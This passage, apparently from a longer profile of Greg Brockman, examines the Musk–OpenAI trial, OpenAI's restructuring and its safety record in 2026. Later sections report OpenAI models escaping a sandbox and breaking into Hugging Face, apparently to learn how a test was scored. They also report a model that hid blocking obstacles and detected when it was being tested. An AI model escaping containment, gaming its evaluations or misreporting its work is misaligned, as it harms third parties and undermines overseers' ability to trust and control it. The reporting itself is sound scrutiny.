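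Sources disagree on the date of Brockman's diary entry. The judge put it in September 2017 and Local News Matters in August. Sherwood News gave 21 August 2018, which must be a mistake for 2017, because Musk had left by then. Atkins (2026) reported in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* that Brockman wrote the entry days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. If so, he was calculating what he would gain by abandoning an assurance he had just given. But Brockman testified that he was at "a fork in the road", choosing between giving Musk total control and raising money as a for-profit without him. He faced that choice before the talks collapsed on 20 September, so August is more likely. In August, everyone involved was openly negotiating over shares in a company.

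An earlier date makes the diary entry less deceitful, but Brockman was still thinking about a billion dollars. The entry also fits poorly with the September email. In that email, he and Sutskever told Musk that they would happily give up equity and personal control to work with him, but in private "the economics" was one of two reasons for refusing.

Brockman wrote a much longer entry on 6 November, and the surrounding text helps OpenAI. After breakfast with Sutskever, he recorded the conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp". He then wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Musk's filing ends the extract there, which makes it look like an admission of deception. In the fuller extract, Brockman goes straight on to look for something true to tell Musk instead, and drafts a reply saying that they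 had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. OpenAI says that Musk had demanded a formal commitment, with two more board seats for himself, and that Brockman and Sutskever never gave it.

This explanation doesn't cover a later passage, where Brockman predicts a nasty fight over any conversion and expects Musk to say, "correctly", that they "weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit without him. OpenAI replies that they had shared their preference with Musk and his staff. If so, it is odd that Brockman thought the accusation would be correct.

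After a meeting with Musk that he thought had gone very well, Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting without him, and "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk's side treats this as a confession. On the stand, Brockman discussed the decision not to remove Musk from the board. According to Lopatto (2026), he and Sutskever thought removing Musk would be right for the mission but wrong personally. On that reading, Brockman was ruling out stealing the non-profit. But days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that maybe they should flip to a for-profit.

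OpenAI had the notes when it published its reply in January 2026, and it reprinted long passages from the November entry. It gave no context for the line about $1 billion or the one about making the billions, though it had good reason to print the surrounding text if that text helped its case.

Brockman had to read the entries to the jury. Ars Technica's *OpenAI president forced to read his personal diary entries to jury* (2026) reports that he found this "very painful" but is not ashamed of what he wrote. He described the notes as a stream of consciousness rather than a straightforward log of what he did or felt, which is a good reason not to treat any one line as a decision. But the thought of getting rich came up more than once, and he wasn't writing to impress anyone.

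### The case on each side

Musk's lawyer Steve Molo told jurors in the opening statement that the defendants "stole a charity", as quoted by Legum (2026) in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*. In the lawyers' account, OpenAI's founding documents stated that it was not organised for anyone's private gain, and Musk gave his $38 million on that basis. They said his co-founders then encouraged him to think the nonprofit would continue while they privately wanted a for-profit without him, and that one of them came to hold a stake worth about $30 billion. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes Musk's other lawyer, Marc Toberoff, on "knowingly false assurances".

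The best support for this story comes from someone outside the dispute. In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an internal email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott's first reaction was close to Musk's, even though he had no lawsuit in mind and his employer stood to gain from the venture.

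OpenAI answers that the mission needed more capital than donors would give, that Musk agreed, and that the talks failed because he wanted control. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) sums up the charge that he was fine with a for-profit as long as he thought he would run it. OpenAI also argues that he sued to damage a competitor of xAI, his own firm. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi, who often doubts Altman's candour, finds Altman's version of the break more accurate than Musk's, but also quotes a report that Altman had made a secret deal with Brockman and Sutskever over the chief executive's title.

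OpenAI has the stronger case on the 2017 negotiations. The emails show that Musk asked for a majority and registered the company, and his lawyers never had a good answer to that. But the need for capital explains only why OpenAI wanted investors, not why Brockman should personally own so much of the result. Molo pressed him on why he had not given away everything beyond the first billion.

### From 2017 back to 2015

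On the worst reading of the diary, Brockman wanted a for-profit in 2017 largely to make himself rich. It is unclear how much that would reveal about why he helped start OpenAI two years earlier.

Brockman's later diary is some evidence of his motives in 2015, since people don't usually start wanting wealth overnight, and Altman's first proposal already included generous rewards for staff. But the situation in 2015 was very different, with no shares in OpenAI to own and no estimate that AGI would cost billions. The pay was also below the market. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that the founding team earned $275,000 plus a small amount of Y Combinator stock, at a time when one researcher they hoped to hire was making $800,000 a year at Facebook. He listed himself among the "special cases" and did not give his own terms. Most importantly, the founders had kept the nonprofit after Musk suggested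 a company. A desire for money that existed in 2015 but was outweighed by other considerations would fit the diary and the emails equally well.

The evidence from 2015 is also hard to compare with the evidence from 2017. The former is mostly emails to Musk, in which people were trying to make a good impression, while the diary passages at the centre of the trial come from 2017. The shift from high ideals in the emails to talk of billions in the diary is probably partly real, but some of it comes from comparing letters to a donor with Brockman's private notes. A diary from the summer of 2015 might show him worrying about AI safety every week, as he now recalls, or wondering about money, or both.

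Musk's fraud theory also depended little on what happened in 2015. Fortune (2026) explained before the trial that a donor has to prove that someone lied when the gift was made. OpenAI pointed out that the disputed assurances came in late 2017 and early 2018, after Musk had given most of his money. Just under $10 million of the $38 million arrived after he left the board. Gonzalez Rogers replied that the timing affected damages and deadlines but did not stop the statements from being fraudulent. So even if Musk had won completely on those assurances, he would have established a deception in 2017 without settling what the founders' motives were in 2015.

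### A verdict about dates

On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jury was advisory, so the final decision was up to Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted its answer at once. She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, according to Fortune (2026). The American Bazaar gives the cut-off dates as 5 August 2021 for the first count and 5 August 2022 for the second, and the jurors accepted OpenAI's argument that any harm to Musk came before those dates.

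The jurors never had to decide whether there had been any harm, because no claims were left for them to deliberate (The Ringer, 2026). The judge had not settled the matter earlier either. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that when she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in March 2025, she called the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but thought it a toss-up whether a charitable trust had ever existed. OpenAI won the case, but the verdict does not prove that its founders were sincere.

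Altman sent Musk draft terms for the profit-making company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk responded to the news by asking Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the company. These disclosures are some evidence against secrecy, since people stealing a charity would not normally send such documents to a donor. Musk's lawyers countered that the disclosures were "bare bones" and hid how much of OpenAI's staff and technology was moving to the new company. Either way, the documents concern how openly the founders changed course years after starting OpenAI.

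PBS reported that Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It is unclear whether he filed an appeal. On a later, undated page about the dispute, OpenAI writes that "the court has affirmed" the verdict, probably referring to Gonzalez Rogers, and doesn't mention an appeal. Any appeal would have to begin with the deadlines, so if Musk won on them, there would most likely be another trial before anyone ruled on what the founders intended.

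## How OpenAI's later conduct compares with its founding aims

OpenAI's founders said at the start that they favoured openness and wanted AI to benefit everyone rather than shareholders. Within six months they were also promising to build safe AI. OpenAI's later conduct is good evidence of what its leaders prioritised when these aims became harder to pursue, but weaker evidence of what the founders intended in 2015, when OpenAI had no investors to repay and no model capable of harming anyone. Most of the staff joined later, so a decision made in 2026 also reflects the wishes of many people who weren't there at the beginning.

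### Benefit to everyone rather than shareholders

In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money and give staff equity. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of the board's members could own a stake in the company at any one time, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

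In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which issues ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can dismiss them. By OpenAI's figures at the time, the foundation owned about 26 percent, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. These percentages will have changed as OpenAI has sold more shares. The foundation would get more shares if the share price had risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

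Whether the public lost by the change depends on how well OpenAI does. Under the cap, the nonprofit would have been paid last and might have received little if the company were only moderately successful. It now owns shares that are worth something whenever other shareholders' are. But if AGI produced wealth on the scale the founders imagined, the nonprofit would have received most of it under the cap, and would receive perhaps a quarter under the new structure. OpenAI gave up the cap when success on that scale looked more likely than it had in 2019.

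OpenAI replies that the foundation still controls the company and is now one of the richest charities in the world, with an initial $25 billion committed to health and to protecting society from the risks of AI. That control is weaker than it sounds, because nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company when the new structure began. Brockman also points to how widely the technology is used, telling Stratechery that ChatGPT has a billion users and that about 300 million people a week ask it about their health. Most of these users own no shares in OpenAI, so the public does benefit, although any popular consumer company could make a similar claim.

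The argument for taking investors' money rests on the cost of compute. Sutskever's 2017 estimate of up to $10 billion in hardware now looks small. By November 2025 OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, while reportedly taking in about $13 billion a year, according to *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (Goldman, 2025). Donations would not have covered that commitment. Brockman ran the building programme and reportedly helped shape the restructuring, which made it easier to raise capital.

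That is a strong argument for having investors of some kind, but a laboratory's need for compute depends partly on how hard it chooses to compete. OpenAI offered in its Charter to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI first. *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, August 2026) cited a source who said that Brockman was assembling a leadership team to help OpenAI overtake Anthropic, its main rival, in sales to businesses.

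The need for capital also doesn't explain why Brockman should own so much of the company. During the trial, Musk's side put Brockman's stake at about $30 billion, more than 200 times the total donations the nonprofit received between 2016 and 2020. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to list its shares, and The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reports that the company is defending a valuation of $852 billion to investors. At that valuation, a $30 billion stake is roughly 3.5 percent of the company.

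OpenAI didn't need equity to recruit Brockman, who was already there. It could say that equity was the normal way to hire people whom Google and Facebook would pay far more, and that a founder without any would have been an odd exception. But Altman was such an exception, at least in 2023, when he told the US Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. Still, Brockman's stake shows only that he accepted great wealth once it was available, not that he helped start OpenAI to get it.

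### Openness

In its first years OpenAI behaved much like a university department, publishing papers and giving away software. The software included Gym, a collection of test environments for programs that learn, released shortly before Brockman's memoir. Even GPT-2, which OpenAI held back at first in 2019 out of caution, was released in part and then, months later, in full (Fortune, 2025).

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was a clearer break from the founding aims. OpenAI's technical report left out the model's size, architecture and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". The founders had expected since early 2016 to share less as AI became more dangerous. Competition was a different and much broader reason to withhold information, since almost any useful detail will help a competitor.

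By September 2026, OpenAI routinely withheld the designs of its new models. When Stratechery asked about Astra, OpenAI's newest model, Brockman said "we're not talking about the internal details and architectures". He gave no reason, and the interviewer didn't ask for one. He disclosed that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI. Disclosing that number promotes the company's scale but doesn't help anyone reproduce the model. But OpenAI hasn't stopped sharing its models entirely. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, a pair of language models that anyone can download and run.

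The safety argument for keeping a model's design secret gives OpenAI little reason to hold back research on the model's risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the dangers of AGI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. This is one former employee's account, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

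The case for restricting access is much stronger for hacking skills, and in early 2026 OpenAI began releasing models with these skills only to defenders it had vetted. Even this policy had a drawback. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face that July, Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with an American model, but the model's safeguards made it useless for this. It then turned to a Chinese model that anyone can download. *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the episode.

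Brockman told Stratechery that restricting access had delayed defenders, and that it was very important not to keep such capabilities locked up in a few laboratories. He had expressed a similar hope in a 2016 draft answer to Wired's fact checker. His position is strikingly consistent after ten years, and it is also convenient for OpenAI, which now sells defenders the tools he thinks they should have.

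### Safety and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI first said they were looking for data that would help them cheat on an assessment. METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI asked to audit the incident, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. In 2019 Brockman and Sutskever had worried that an operator might give AGI the wrong goals. In this incident, highly capable models pursued a goal that nobody at OpenAI wanted, without a malicious outsider steering them towards it.

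California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the company endangered the public by building AI without safeguards, and that the attack was a foreseeable result. California still has to prove these allegations.

Brockman's first public response was rather breezy. He told journalists in New York that the incident was "indicative of just the moment that we're in", and that it showed how good OpenAI's models were at cybersecurity. OpenAI had ended its announcement by inviting defenders to apply for access to those models. Some observers wondered whether the company had staged the incident, but Forlini found no evidence of that and pointed to news reports that OpenAI's safety teams were alarmed.

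About three weeks later, Brockman was franker. In *The Defender's Window*, published on the blog that still carries "My path to OpenAI", he wrote that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models" and that OpenAI was strengthening its safety requirements. Most of the post is advice to other companies on protecting themselves, often with OpenAI's products, although he notes that competitors sell such tools too. The admission deserves some credit, because an executive preparing to list a company's shares has little to gain from writing that the company misjudged its own models.

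Stratechery's interviewer pressed Brockman harder in September, asking why OpenAI hadn't used its models to check its own defences, given that it had announced its programme for trusted defenders in February because it saw these capabilities coming. Brockman replied that the models had been inside a sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from other systems. He said earlier models would have found far fewer weaknesses, though he allowed that a couple of months before "could have also been the time". Since the incident, OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work and used Astra to search its own systems for flaws.

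He also said that, in the first months of 2026, some of OpenAI's best engineers had built the most secure sandbox they could on cloud infrastructure. This was meant to show foresight, but it makes the July escape harder to explain. Either OpenAI ran the test outside its best sandbox, or the models got out of that one. Brockman didn't say which. His point about timing is fair, since weak models are bad at finding a sandbox's flaws, but by July OpenAI had models good enough to find the way out.

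OpenAI also showed some caution that slowed it down. It finished training GPT-4 in about August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, when it said it had spent six months making the model safer. In 2026, Brockman mentioned the delay while explaining that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT with a weaker model in November 2022 to get its servers ready for GPT-4. The delay probably gave OpenAI time both to make GPT-4 safer and to prepare its servers. Even so, Brockman says it was obvious from the first conversation that GPT-4 was "going to change the world", and a company that cared only about being first could have released it sooner.

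After the Hugging Face incident, Altman told TIME that getting safety right was more important than "any company's momentum", and OpenAI made Astra's release depend on new safeguards. Astra came out in September, so the pause can't have been very long.

OpenAI also publishes unfavourable test results. In November 2026 it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than its predecessor in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that had blocked its work. The accompanying system card recorded more signs that the model could detect when it was being tested. This makes the good results harder to trust, because a model might behave better when it detects a test.

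### Brockman and the disputes of 2026

Brockman now has more say over these choices than he has had for years. In OpenAI's early days he effectively ran the lab while Altman was busy at Y Combinator. He lost his seat on the nonprofit's board in November 2023, when the directors briefly fired Altman, and in August 2024 he took a sabbatical of several months. When he returned, he took charge of a group responsible for computing power, Goldman reported. In the summer of 2026 he also took over the duties of Fidji Simo, a senior executive who had stepped down because of illness. According to The Next Web, this left him overseeing OpenAI's most important and profitable projects.

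The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* connects this new authority with the argument over safety. It begins in August, when Brockman called Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, to tell her that her time at OpenAI was ending after only eight months. Her successor, Dali Rajic, came from Wiz, a cybersecurity company owned by Google. Whatever Brockman intends, the push into cybersecurity creates a tension, because OpenAI hopes to sell a skill that it failed to contain in July.

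OpenAI was reorganising its safety staff at about the same time. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president in July, and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

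Calcalist quoted Brockman defending the reorganisation as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". He may well be right that safety researchers can do more if they work beside the people who train a model. They may also find it harder to object to a launch if they answer to managers who want it to go ahead. The Next Web pointed out in August that OpenAI had not said who now signs off on its assessments of what a model can do. Outsiders can't tell whether the merger strengthened or weakened safety unless they know whether that person can stop a release.

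Staff have opposed Brockman more openly over politics. In August 2025 he and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs, which are American political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Fortune (2025) reported that the network aimed to support AI-friendly candidates and block burdensome regulation. Brockman and his wife, Anna, have given it $25 million, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. He calls his outlook "optimistic realism".

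An employee told Transformer that staff challenged Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, about OpenAI's links to Leading the Future at a tense meeting in May 2026. On 1 June OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the group, which it says it neither funds nor directs. However, one of the group's operatives has called OpenAI a "corporate funder" with "a say". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had shown employees a preview of a blog post that same day. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) opens with that preview and uses internal Slack messages to describe the company's politics.

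Seven OpenAI employees went further and gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, noted that the donors included researchers who study AI's risks. They gave far less than Brockman, but it is unusual for employees to fund opposition to their own company's president. Someone can oppose a particular law and still care about safety, and in July Brockman said that the important policy questions included how to evaluate a model and understand its alignment. But the founders had presented OpenAI as a counterweight to laboratories that might put themselves first, and regulation is another counterweight that would also apply to OpenAI.

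In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and called their conduct a "breach of trust". The three accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety.

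*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives their individual accounts in more detail. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally but never in writing, that it had dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job". Wang said the company accused her of getting into an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it. In a joint letter on 8 October, all three denied leaking to The Information concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor Astra. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident.

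Since OpenAI has not published its specific reasons, outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair. The three also wrote that the company might use their firing to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors less access. That fear will be easier to check, because METR will know how much access OpenAI gives it.
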